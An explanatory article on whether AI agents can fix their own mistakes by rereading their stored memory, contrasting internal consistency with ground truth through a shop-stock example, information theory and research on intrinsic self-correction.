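# Can an AI agent correct its errors by checking its own record? Ground truth versus internal consistency

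## What an agent's record is and what it can be checked against

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly acts through tools such as a web browser or a database, sees the results and decides what to do next. Many agents now work for weeks or months. The model carries nothing over from one task to the next, so developers give the agent a record, which is text stored outside the model where the agent notes what it did, saw and concluded, and which it reads again later. The agent can also use the record to look for its own mistakes, by comparing a new figure with an old one or redoing a calculation from figures it noted earlier. A mismatch shows that something has gone wrong. Whether an error produces a mismatch depends mostly on what the record contains and where each entry came from.

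### Why an agent needs a record

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developers adjust during training, and on the text in its context window, the limited amount that it can process at once. Software turns the model into an agent by putting a task and a list of available tools into the window. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until it finishes the task.

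None of this changes the weights. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that without outside storage, a model has to carry earlier experience, facts about the user and half-finished work inside an "ephemeral prompt". Agents that appear to run continuously face this problem constantly, because they are mostly off. Anthropic's guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes a cycle in which an event wakes the agent, and the agent works through its loop, saves information about what happened for the next run to build on, and goes back to sleep.

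In most deployed agents, the weights stay fixed between tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) explains that these agents adapt through changes in their stored experience and in how they use it. Developers could in principle train each new fact into the weights, but *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) explains why most do not. Every addition requires more training, a fact such as a user's birthday is hard to find in the weights, and methods for deleting it are immature. A text store is easier to manage because a developer can open it, read an entry and delete it.

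Anthropic defines "agent memory" in much the same way. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's research, the term covers knowledge the model gains from experience and keeps between sessions. It excludes weight changes, anything the model picks up within a single conversation, and compaction, in which the model summarises the older part of a conversation to continue in a fresh context window.

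### Writing, managing and reading

In this example, an agent keeps the stock notes for a shop. It reads suppliers' messages, gets counts from a scanner above the shelf, and reorders boxes when they run low. There are fourteen boxes on the shelf.

Du describes the memory of such an agent as a loop of writing, managing and reading, and states it in two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\ g_t\big)$$

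$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, such as the owner's question whether to order more boxes. $M_t$ is the current store, and $\mathcal{R}$ retrieves the entries that bear on the input. $g_t$ is the agent's current goals, such as keeping the shelf from running empty. The model $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, uses these to produce the action $a_t$, such as an order for twenty boxes. In the second equation, $\mathcal{U}$ updates the store using the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the environment (the supplier's confirmation) and $r_t$, any signal of how well the action turned out. The weights $\theta$ have no time index because they are the same at every step, and only $M$ changes.

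Writing a record is harder than it looks because the agent has to choose what to keep before it knows what comes next. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) starts from this difficulty. A scanner reading of 14 seems unnecessary on a day when nobody asks about boxes. If a note turns out to be wrong a week later, that reading may be the only evidence of what the agent originally saw.

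Managing is everything that happens to entries afterwards. The operator $\mathcal{U}$ may summarise entries, merge duplicates, rank entries by importance, resolve contradictions or delete entries. Some designs use fixed rules to decide what to do, while others let the model decide by calling memory tools. Developers have also begun to train models specifically to manage entries.

An agent retrieves only the entries that look relevant, because loading the whole store at once would overwhelm the context window, as Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation points out. A common method converts each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the entries whose numbers are closest to the query's. The most similar entry is not always the most useful one, though, and an entry that the search misses can't affect the agent's output. In the formula that *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*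 (2026) gives for that output, the store has an effect only through the retrieval term. This limits self-checking, because if the scanner's 14 is still in the store next to a note that gives 41, and the search returns only the note, the agent won't see the contradiction.

The two equations also depend on each other. The agent's actions affect what it writes, which then affects its later actions, so, in Du's words, "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

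### Who wrote an entry, and whether it can change

Some entries come from the environment and enter the record unchanged, such as a tool's output, a sensor reading, a test result or a message from a user. The model writes other entries itself, such as notes, summaries, lessons or scores. In the shop, the scanner's "14" is environment-written, and "plenty of boxes, no order before Friday" is agent-written.

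An agent's raw observations and the memories it derives from them are easy to confuse once both are plain text in the same file. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how to trace what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask memory systems to keep raw observations separate from extracted facts, inferred memories and revised memories. They also want each entry to include its source, date, author and supporting evidence. If an entry lacks this information, they warn, a later check "can inspect only its surface content, not its evidential basis".

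The survey also offers a useful test of how far to trust a line in a log, which is whether the line depends on the agent's account of itself. If the software that runs the agent logs a call to the scanner at nine o'clock and the result 14, that line does not. If the agent then writes that it placed an order because of the scan, that line is self-report and is weaker evidence, since a model may cite something it did not use or act on a note it never mentions. Wang and colleagues apply the same caution to an agent's written reasoning, which is text the model produced and not a direct observation of how it reached its answer. Even a complete, raw transcript of a session therefore mixes tool results written by the environment with explanations written by the agent.

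An entry written by the environment can still be false, because it guarantees only that the message arrived, not that its content was right. Some of these entries are also better evidence than others. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) contrasts a first-hand observation with a claim that an untrusted agent passes on. The shop has both, since the scanner's figure depends on the boxes themselves, while the supplier's figure depends on what somebody at the supplier typed. Du suggests a similar ranking, with a user's statement above the agent's own inference. This is a sensible default, but users make mistakes too, and the agent can't use the ranking to detect them.

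Stores also differ in whether old entries can change. An append-only store takes new entries and never alters or removes the old ones. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou write the update as

$$M_{k+1} = M_k \cup \{(\tau_k, e_k, y_k)\}$$

where $\tau_k$ is the $k$-th task, $e_k$ the agent's trajectory (the sequence of its actions and observations) and $y_k$ the outcome. The store after a task is the store before it plus one more item. A rewritten store works differently: the agent, or a program acting for it, edits, merges and replaces entries as new material comes in. Du gives the example of a user who corrects an agent's date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1. An append-only store keeps three corrections. A rewritten one may keep only the conclusion that the user prefers the day before the month.

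The rewritten version is shorter, easier to retrieve and more useful, provided the conclusion is right. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls each such rewrite lossy and argues for keeping the raw episodes. It also concedes that raw histories grow without bound and that agents will eventually need some form of abstraction. But the append-only store is clearly better for catching errors, because it still contains the evidence from which the agent drew its conclusion, whereas a rewrite can remove the only entry that contradicted that conclusion.

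Several systems try to combine a memory that can be updated with a record of where its contents came from. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory files that agents can edit and a log of every change, which lets a developer see which agent and session an entry came from and restore an earlier version. *MoM* (2026) keeps the current state of each matter on top of a ledger that shows where the information came from.

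Whether an agent wrote an entry is separate from whether it can edit that entry. An agent can write its own opinions in an append-only diary, and it can save a scanner reading in a file that it later edits. Once the agent has edited the reading, it is an agent-written entry.

### Ground truth and internal consistency

Ground truth is the fact that makes a claim right or wrong, regardless of what the agent or its record contains. For the claim "there are 14 boxes", it is the number of boxes on the shelf. Internal consistency means that the agent's outputs and record entries agree with one another. Du compares the record to what control theory calls a belief state, a summary of past observations that stands in for a world the agent cannot see directly. The agent plans from this summary, but whether its orders succeed depends on what is actually on the shelf.

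True statements cannot contradict each other, so if one entry in a record puts the number of boxes at 14 and another puts it at 41 for the same moment, at least one of them is false. But a record can be consistent and still be wrong. The supplier's message, the agent's note and last night's summary may all give 41 when the actual count is different.

A contradiction also doesn't show which entry is wrong. An agent that finds both 14 and 41 can restore agreement by changing either number to match the other. If it has a good reason to trust one entry more, such as knowing that the first is a scanner reading and the second is its own copy of that reading, the check can move it towards the truth. If it simply prefers the figure that appears more often, or the one it wrote most recently, it may replace a correct entry with a false one, leaving a record that has fewer visible problems but is less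 accurate.

The central question about self-checking is whether comparison with the record brings an agent closer to the truth or only makes it more consistent with what it did before. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) argues that a trajectory alone cannot establish that a lesson the agent draws from a finished task is correct, general or current. The trajectory can still refute a lesson, for instance by containing a case in which the lesson failed, so the record is worth consulting.

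### Four ways to get the stock wrong

The agent in the shop can end up with a false note in at least four ways, and they look quite different to a reader who has only the record.

| Error | What happened | Trace in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Copying error | The scanner returned 14 and the agent wrote 41 | A conflict between reading and note, if the reading is still there |
| Reasoning error | With 14 boxes and a use of 3 a day, the agent wrote that they last 6 days | A conclusion that does not follow, if both figures are still there |
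| Input error | The supplier's message gave 41 and the agent noted 41 | None: message and note agree |
| Stale entry | There were 14 boxes last week and there are 9 now | No conflict, at most an old date |

In a copying error, the agent had the right information but copied it wrongly, so it can correct the error by finding the original information again. Whether it can do this depends on how its record is stored. If the agent condenses the morning's entries into "41 boxes, no order needed" and deletes the scan, it can no longer recover the correct figure from its record.

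In a reasoning error, the agent had enough information but drew the wrong conclusion. Suppose the record shows 14 boxes, used at three a day, and the agent concludes that they will last six days. Six days would take 18 boxes, so they will run out on the fifth day. The agent can find this error from the record alone by redoing the calculation correctly. But the record can't be used to determine whether a model that got the calculation wrong the first time will get it right the second time.

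With an input error, the information is already wrong when it reaches the agent. The agent may copy the message accurately and reason from it correctly, and every later note based on the message will agree with it. The resulting entry, "41 boxes", is identical to the one the copying error produced. The two cases differ in the material next to the note, which is a reading of 14 for the copying error and a message with the same wrong number for the input error. An agent that has only the note cannot tell which error occurred. If the record also holds a recent scan, the scan will conflict with the message, but the agent is then using a second source rather than comparing the message with its own notes.

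Unlike the other errors, the stale entry was correct when it was written. The scanner reading beside it was correct too, and the two still agree. Du recommends that agents prefer the newest version of an entry, which works when a newer version exists. Wang and colleagues propose that each entry show when it was created or updated and whether later observations have replaced it. A date gives the agent reason to doubt an old entry, and if the record also contains the usual sales rate of three boxes a day, the agent can work out that a week-old count of 14 no longer holds. It cannot work out the new count. At the usual rate the shelf would be empty by now, but sales were slow that week and nine boxes remain.

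## Errors a record can repair without outside information

The stock agent can correct some of its mistakes without checking the shelf again, because the right figure is still in its record or can be worked out from other figures there. Forgotten details are the simplest case. An agent might leave a user's allergy out of a summary because it wrote the summary before anyone asked about restaurants. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "write-before-query" barrier.

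The TierMem system answers from short summaries by default. If a component called the router classifies a summary as insufficient, the system goes back to a raw log that cannot be changed. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, TierMem was 85.1% accurate, compared with 87.3% for an agent that always read the raw log, and it processed 54.1% less input text than that agent.

This kind of repair depends on keeping the original text. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) compared several stores on a benchmark called MEME. A model that received exactly the sessions containing the evidence scored 61.60%. Two systems that kept the raw conversation and searched it scored 57.54% and 57.46%. Stores that replaced the conversation with extracted facts or summaries scored 7.58 to 29.38 points lower than the raw evidence, even when the model had access to everything in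 them. Some of that gap probably has other causes, since models also overlook material in the middle of a long text.

Rewriting can also make a surviving detail harder to find. *Memory Tax* (2026) gives examples in which one message is split into several entries and the crucial one ranks low in the search results, or in which the detail sits inside a long profile about other things. Sometimes the new wording no longer matches the question. The system in *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) avoids these problems by keeping complete chat logs and letting the agent search them, and it performs about as well as more elaborate memory designs.

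Contradictions are harder to repair when the record gives no reason to prefer one entry. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 541 cases in which a user's memories conflict and nothing in the store resolves the conflict. In one type of case, the user wants different things in different settings and the question leaves out the setting. A majority vote among the entries tied in 28.0% of these cases, and in 71.5% the margin was one entry or none. The five models tested were better at noticing a conflict than at asking the question that would resolve it.

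Copying errors are common when a model rewrites long texts. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 professions and asked for edits in reversible pairs, such as splitting a ledger by expense category and then merging it again. A perfect model would return the original after each pair. Each step started from the previous step's output, so errors accumulated. After 20 steps, the three strongest models had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8% after two steps and 80.9% after 20.

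Laban and colleagues could measure the damage because they had kept the original documents to compare against. An agent that keeps its originals can do the same, at least for the parts its edits were not supposed to change.

### What an error-correcting code restores

Engineers have studied this kind of repair since the 1940s. In 1950, Richard Hamming of Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced a family of codes that locate and reverse such errors. The Hamming (7,4) code adds three check bits to every four bits of data.

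Four bits are enough for any number from 0 to 15, so they can hold the shop's count of 14, which is 1110 in binary. The data bits go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit makes the number of ones in its group even:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
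|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeword for 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same with bit 5 flipped | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Codeword for 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a fault flips bit 5. The data bits now read 1010, which is 10 in decimal. Checks 1 and 4 fail because their groups each contain an odd number of ones, while check 2 passes. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 1 + 4 = 5, the position of the flipped bit. The decoder flips that bit back and recovers 14 without anyone recounting the boxes.

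Now suppose there are 14 boxes on the shelf, but the supplier's message gives the count as 11 and the agent encodes 11. The codeword is 0110011, and all three checks pass. If a fault then flips bit 6, checks 2 and 4 fail, and their sum locates the error at bit 6. The decoder restores the codeword for 11, which is still the wrong count. The check bits depend only on the data bits, so they can reveal only damage that happens after encoding.

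The code also fails when too many bits flip. If bits 4 and 5 of the codeword for 14 both flip, only check 1 fails. The decoder then flips bit 1, which was correct, and produces the codeword for 10. All three checks now pass even though the number is wrong, because the checks only test whether the bits are consistent with each other.

An agent's record has some redundancy of this kind, such as a scan beside a note or a total beside the figures it was calculated from. But nobody designed that redundancy to catch a known number of errors.

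### Why checking adds no information about the world

Information theory gives a more general version of this argument. The mutual information between two quantities measures how much learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other, on average:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X)$, the entropy of $X$, is the initial uncertainty in bits, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains after learning $Y$. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

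Let $W$ be the state of the world, $R$ the agent's record and $Z$ the record after the agent has checked and revised it. If the agent uses only $R$ to produce $Z$, then $Z$ depends on $W$ only through $R$. Mathematicians call this a Markov chain and write it $W \to R \to Z$. For any such chain, as TU Berlin's *Fundamental Inequalities* explains, the data processing inequality holds:

$$I(W;Z) \le I(W;R)$$

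So the revised record can't contain more information about the world than the original one did, however the agent revises it.

Consider a sensor that reports whether the shelf needs refilling and is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the initial uncertainty is one bit. After a reading, the remaining uncertainty is

$$h(0.2) = -0.2\log_2 0.2 - 0.8\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.72$$

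bits, so the reading carries about 0.28 bits. Suppose the agent logs one reading and reads the log a hundred times. It gets the same answer every time, and that answer is still only 80% likely to be right. A hundred fresh readings with independent errors would be much better evidence, but they would be new information.

More sophisticated processing doesn't help here. Fano's inequality, which connects uncertainty to error rates, states that for a yes/no question

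$$H(W \mid Z) \le h(P_e)$$

where $P_e$ is the probability of a wrong answer. Checking can't bring the uncertainty below 0.72 bits, so $h(P_e)$ must be at least 0.72, which means an error rate of at least 20%.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) builds this principle into a procedure for auditing new memories, which compares each proposed memory with the earlier interactions it came from, including passages the agent did not cite. The procedure does not treat existing memories derived from the same history as independent evidence. If the agent has written "41 boxes" in three summaries of one message, the summaries together support the claim no better than the message does.

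The inequality also explains why deletion can lose information permanently. Processing preserves all the information about $W$ only if $Z$ is a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything relevant to $W$. For a question about stock at nine o'clock, "14 boxes at nine o'clock" may be sufficient. But if the agent records only "plenty of boxes" and deletes the scan, no later processing of that phrase can recover the number.

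### Lacking information and lacking computation

The inequality limits information, which isn't the same as accuracy. Suppose the agent has misunderstood the sensor's manual and writes down the opposite of every reading. Its notes are right only 20% of the time, but they still carry 0.28 bits, because anyone who knows about the reversal can reverse them again and be right 80% of the time. If the manual is in the record, the agent can reread it, discover the mistake and raise its accuracy from 20% to 80% without learning anything new about the shelf.

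Mathematics is the extreme case because a well-posed question determines its answer. If $W$ is the answer and $R$ contains the question, then $H(W \mid R) = 0$. An agent can correct a wrong answer without violating the inequality, because $R$ contained the information from the start and the agent only had to compute the answer.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance by working out 40² − 3². Far fewer can name the prime factors of 1591, although they are the same two numbers, 43 and 37. Many formal theories of knowledge can't describe this difference because they assume that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which philosophers call the problem of logical omniscience. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* examines an alternative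 called "algorithmic knowledge". Roughly, an agent knows a statement if its algorithm returns "Yes" for that statement, so an agent with a better algorithm can know more from the same facts.

Stalnaker's example also shows that self-checking can be worthwhile, because confirming an answer often takes less work than finding it. An agent that has written down 43 and 41 as the factors of 1591 can multiply them, get 1763 and see that something is wrong. Programs that check mathematical proofs rely on the same difference in effort.

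A given model may fail to make a correction that is possible in principle. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer.

### Can processing create "usable" information?

Some researchers argue that Shannon's definition of information is unsuitable for real agents because it ignores the cost of computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to $\mathcal{V}$, the set of prediction methods available to an observer:

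$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The first term on the right is the lowest average prediction loss the observer can achieve without seeing $X$, and the second is the lowest it can achieve with $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, the result is ordinary mutual information.

Their main example is an encrypted message $X$, where $Y$ is something that an observer wants to predict from it. An observer who can read but not decrypt gets almost nothing from $X$. If somebody applies the decryption algorithm $t$, the observer can suddenly make good predictions, so

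$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X) \to Y) > I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) \approx 0$$

Processing has increased the usable information, which the data processing inequality forbids for Shannon's kind.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, reached a similar position by studying a puzzle about BERT, a language model that converts sentences into lists of numbers. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) had proved that these numbers can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself, yet in practice they are far more useful to other programs. Pimentel and Cotterell therefore measured how much information an agent with limited data and imperfect beliefs can extract, and showed that processing can increase this amount. They also proved that, under a weak assumption about the agent's beliefs, it never exceeds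 the true mutual information, which is Shannon's limit.

The blogger lydianottingham, who is not trained in the field and expresses high uncertainty, correctly objects that in both of these examples the extra information enters through the choice of processing function. One of Pimentel and Cotterell's proofs uses a function that subtracts the true mean of a distribution, which the agent isn't supposed to know. BERT's developers trained it on a huge amount of text that does not appear in the equations.

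The objection is less convincing for encryption. Xu and colleagues assume that the public key is known, and in RSA, the encryption scheme they use, anyone who can factor a very large number can work out the private key from the public one. This is the same problem as factoring 1591, on a larger scale. Finding the key takes an enormous amount of computation, but no observation of the world.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives another example that is hard to explain by outside data. The program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength from the rules of the game and a short learning algorithm, without any human games. Finzi and colleagues conclude that information depends on how much computing time the observer has, and they distinguish between structure the observer can learn and content that looks random to it.

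They also show that computation doesn't always produce something worth learning. They trained language models to predict the output of cellular automata, simple programs that repeatedly update a row of cells by a fixed rule. One rule produced a pattern that the models learned almost immediately, another produced what looked like pure noise, and a third produced complex structure that the models kept learning as training continued.

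Much of this dispute is about which quantity to call information. Both sides' results are compatible for an agent with a record. Computation can make information usable when it is hard to extract from the record, but it can't make the logged sensor reading more than 80% accurate.

### The model's weights as a second source

The blogger's point about BERT applies to any agent built on a language model. Its developers trained the weights $\theta$ on a vast amount of text about the world, so when the agent revises its record, the result depends on $W$ through $\theta$ as well as through $R$. The simple chain $W \to R \to Z$ no longer holds, and the correct limit is

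$$I(W;Z) \le I(W;R,\theta) = I(W;R) + I(W;\theta \mid R)$$

The last term is the information about the world that the weights add to the record. *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws* (Buscemi, 2016) proves that data-processing inequalities hold exactly when a system is "computationally isolated", meaning that it evolves without an external memory. A language model rereading its notes is not isolated, because its weights act as an external memory.

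There is a similar result for individual strings of data. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* proves that if a program $q$ computes $z$ from the shortest description of $x$, then, up to a small constant,

$$I(z:y) \le I(x:y) + K(q)$$

where $K(q)$ is the length of the shortest program that does the same as $q$. The Hamming decoder is a very short program, so it can add almost nothing. A model with billions of weights can be a very long one, and the formula then allows it to add a lot.

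Suppose the supplier promises delivery on 31 November and the agent copies the date into all its notes. The notes agree with each other and with the message. A model that learned in training that November has 30 days can still spot the mistake when it rereads the notes, but it can't tell which day the supplier meant.

The weights are much less useful for checking the number of boxes on a particular shelf this morning, which was not in the training data. They may give the agent reason to doubt a count of 41,000 boxes in a small shop, but not a count of 41. The agent had the same weights when it wrote the note, so rereading helps only if it failed to use that knowledge the first time. The agent may also replace a correct entry with a false one, because some of what a model has learned is wrong or out of date.

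### The four stock errors

The agent can correct the miscopied 41 as long as it still has the scan. If it has deleted the scan, it might suspect that it swapped the digits, but it would have the same reason to suspect a correct 41.

The six-day estimate is a computation error. The stock and the daily use already determine the correct answer, so the data processing inequality doesn't prevent the agent from correcting the estimate.

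If the supplier's message gives the wrong number, the agent is like the decoder that received the codeword for 11. The agent can preserve the message and correct every later copying error, but its count will still be wrong.

With a stale entry, the world changes and the record stays the same. Let $W_0$ be the state of the shelf when the agent made the entry and $W_1$ its state later. If nobody acts on the record in the meantime, the data processing inequality gives

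$$I(R;W_1) \le I(R;W_0)$$

The agent can break this condition by acting, because an order for twenty boxes makes the record informative about next week's stock. Without such an action, the entry becomes less informative as it ages. If the shelf has a 10% chance each week of switching between needing a refill and not needing one, a logged reading that was 80% accurate at first is 74% accurate after a week and carries about 0.17 bits of information about whether the shelf needs a refill. After ten weeks it is 53% accurate, barely better than chance, while a new reading from the same sensor would be 80% accurate.

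## Reviewing an answer when nothing new has been learned

Suppose the stock agent rereads its mistaken six-day estimate before placing an order, using the same model and the same information as when it made the mistake. Researchers call this kind of review intrinsic self-correction. The agent may correct the error or miss it, and on another day it may change an estimate that was right, so review helps only if the agent fixes more answers than it spoils.

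### One review, then many

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe a review with two probabilities. The confidence level, CL, is the chance that a right answer is still right afterwards. The critique score, CS, is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If $p_t$ is the share of right answers after $t$ reviews, then

$$p_{t+1} = p_t\,CL + (1-p_t)\,CS$$

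If an agent with a CL of 0.95 and a CS of 0.10 reviews 100 of its own estimates and 80 are right, it will on average spoil four of those and fix two of the other 20, which leaves 78 right. If only 50 are right, it will on average spoil 2.5 and fix five, so accuracy rises to 52.5%. The agent is equally good at reviewing in both cases, but in the first it has more right answers to spoil. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) calculates the change in accuracy in the same way. It has a model produce several answers, takes the most common one, and subtracts regressions from recoveries at each round.

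Gains and losses balance when $p(1-CL) = (1-p)\,CS$, which gives

$$p^* = \frac{CS}{1-CL+CS}$$

For this agent, $p^*$ is 0.10/0.15, or about 0.67. It is also where repeated reviews lead. Subtracting $p^*$ from both sides of the first equation gives

$$p_{t+1}-p^* = (CL-CS)(p_t-p^*)$$

so each review leaves 85% of the remaining distance to 67%. After ten reviews, the agent that started at 80% has fallen to 69%, and the one that started at 50% has climbed to 63%.

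The limit depends only on the ratio of the fixing rate to the spoiling rate. An agent that fixes 2% of its wrong answers per review and spoils 1% of its right ones also ends up at 67%, but needs far more rounds. *MarkovScale* (2026) and *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) use the same two-state model. The second paper applies it to long loops of checking and rewriting, where no single check has to be reliable.

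Yang and colleagues tested their theory on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, and eight datasets, though not on every combination. They estimated CL, CS and the starting accuracy from a single review, predicted the accuracy curve, and then ran five rounds, which closely matched the prediction. In another test, they supplied the first answers for Llama3-8B, a small open model, and varied the share that were correct from 0% to 100%. Accuracy converged to the same level each time, so review made the results worse when all the supplied answers were correct.

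The wording of the request also matters. When Yang and colleagues asked the same model "Are you sure?" about school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from round to round. They attribute this to a lower CL, which pulled the limit below the starting accuracy.

The formula uses averages, but some wrong answers are harder to fix than others. Suppose an agent starts with 100 wrong answers and never spoils a right one. In each review, it has a 20% chance of fixing each of the first 50 and no chance of fixing the rest. Its accuracy will level off at 50%, because the wrong answers that remain are increasingly ones it can't fix. The formula predicts that accuracy will eventually reach 100%, because it keeps CS at its starting value of 0.10, with CL at 1. Yang and colleagues found that CL and CS stayed nearly constant over several rounds for Llama3-8B, so the approximation seems reasonable for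 a handful of reviews but riskier for hundreds.

An answer that has stopped changing isn't necessarily right either. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, repeatedly asked a small model to make its text less toxic. The model's output settled after about six rounds on average, and its uncertainty fell. They also gave the model immoral instructions in every round and compared its internal activity with a pattern associated with non-toxic text. The activity settled then too, but on the toxic side.

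### Why checking can be easier than answering

If a model could judge an answer only as well as it could produce one, review would have little to offer. For some problems judging is clearly easier, as with multiplying two proposed factors of 1591. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how far language models benefit from this. They had a model write 128 answers to each question, had it grade them all, threw out those with low grades, and compared the accuracy of what was left with the accuracy of the whole batch. They call the difference the generation-verification gap:

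$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

$J(f)$ is the average score of the answers that model $f$ writes. $\hat u_g$ is the grade that model $g$ gives an answer, and $w$ turns that grade into a weight, which in these experiments meant either keeping or discarding the answer. When a model grades its own work, $f$ and $g$ are the same. A positive gap means the model's grades contain some information about which answers are right.

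On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly any grading method, even though they solved some of the problems. Medium and large models had one when they explained their reasoning before grading. More surprisingly, only the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, gained anything on sudoku, although checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. It solved 8.8% of four-by-four puzzles, and filtering its answers added 17 percentage points. The smaller models apparently couldn't check grids reliably.

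On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model. Song and colleagues expected this, because a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, and grading its own answer gives it little further evidence.

More recent work suggests that this is too simple. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and when training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce it before the ability to recognise it. So a model can recognise some facts that it hasn't seen often enough to recall.

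OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was better at checking basketball scores from around 2013 than at recalling them. It produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted right scores 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. More reasoning effort made it more likely to accept any score, right or wrong, but didn't meaningfully improve its recall or its overall accuracy at checking.

Davidson and colleagues supplied the scores to be checked, whereas an agent reviewing its own work has to come up with the alternative itself. An agent that recalls the wrong score may correctly reject it and still not know the right one. This may be part of why Song and colleagues found so little gain on trivia.

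Recognition can also fail on stale entries. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. The new training text contained no statement that the old answer no longer held. An agent may therefore approve an outdated note when it checks the note against what its model learned in training.

### Early gains that relied on the correct answers

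In 2023, several papers reported that language models could improve their reasoning by reviewing it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined those experiments. In two of the best known, the researchers checked the model's answer against the correct one, ended the review if it was right, and let the model try again if it was wrong. This fixes CL at 1, because the model never gets a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. An agent in use doesn't have the correct answers, and it wouldn't need to review its work if it did.

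Huang and colleagues ran the procedure both ways. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and wrote feedback, then answered again given that feedback, for up to two rounds. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | Review stopped by the correct answer | One review without it | Two reviews without it |
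|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA probably collapsed because the test's wrong options often look relevant to the question. Asking the model to look for problems can push it from a right option to a plausible wrong one. In the version that used the correct answers, the same readiness to switch helped, because the model only switched away from wrong options.

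Other ways of asking for a review lowered accuracy less, but none raised it. With the mildest request, GPT-4 Turbo went from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K. Llama-2, a weaker model, fell from 62.0% to 41.5% after two rounds of the same request.

Huang and colleagues found a different problem in the evidence for Self-Refine, a method in which a model critiques and rewrites its own output. The Self-Refine paper reported a rise from 44.0% to 67.0% on a task that required text containing a long list of given words, but the gain came from review instructions that described the task more completely than the first instruction did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first instruction, the model scored 81.8% before review, and reviewing its text lowered the score to 75.1%.

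### Training a model to review

These experiments relied on instructions alone. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own answers, using a set of competition-style mathematics problems called MATH. Before training, the model solved 52.6% of the problems at the first attempt and 41.4% after reviewing its solutions. In the review, it corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of all the problems and changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%.

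To improve review, Kumar and colleagues trained models to imitate examples of successful reviews. They tried several versions, and the best gained 1.8 points from review. Some of the examples paired the model's wrong solutions with right ones, but what it learned from fixing those mistakes didn't carry over well to the new ones it made after training. The model also tended to stop editing its answers. When the researchers added examples in which both attempts were right, one version never changed a right answer to a wrong one or a wrong answer to a right one.

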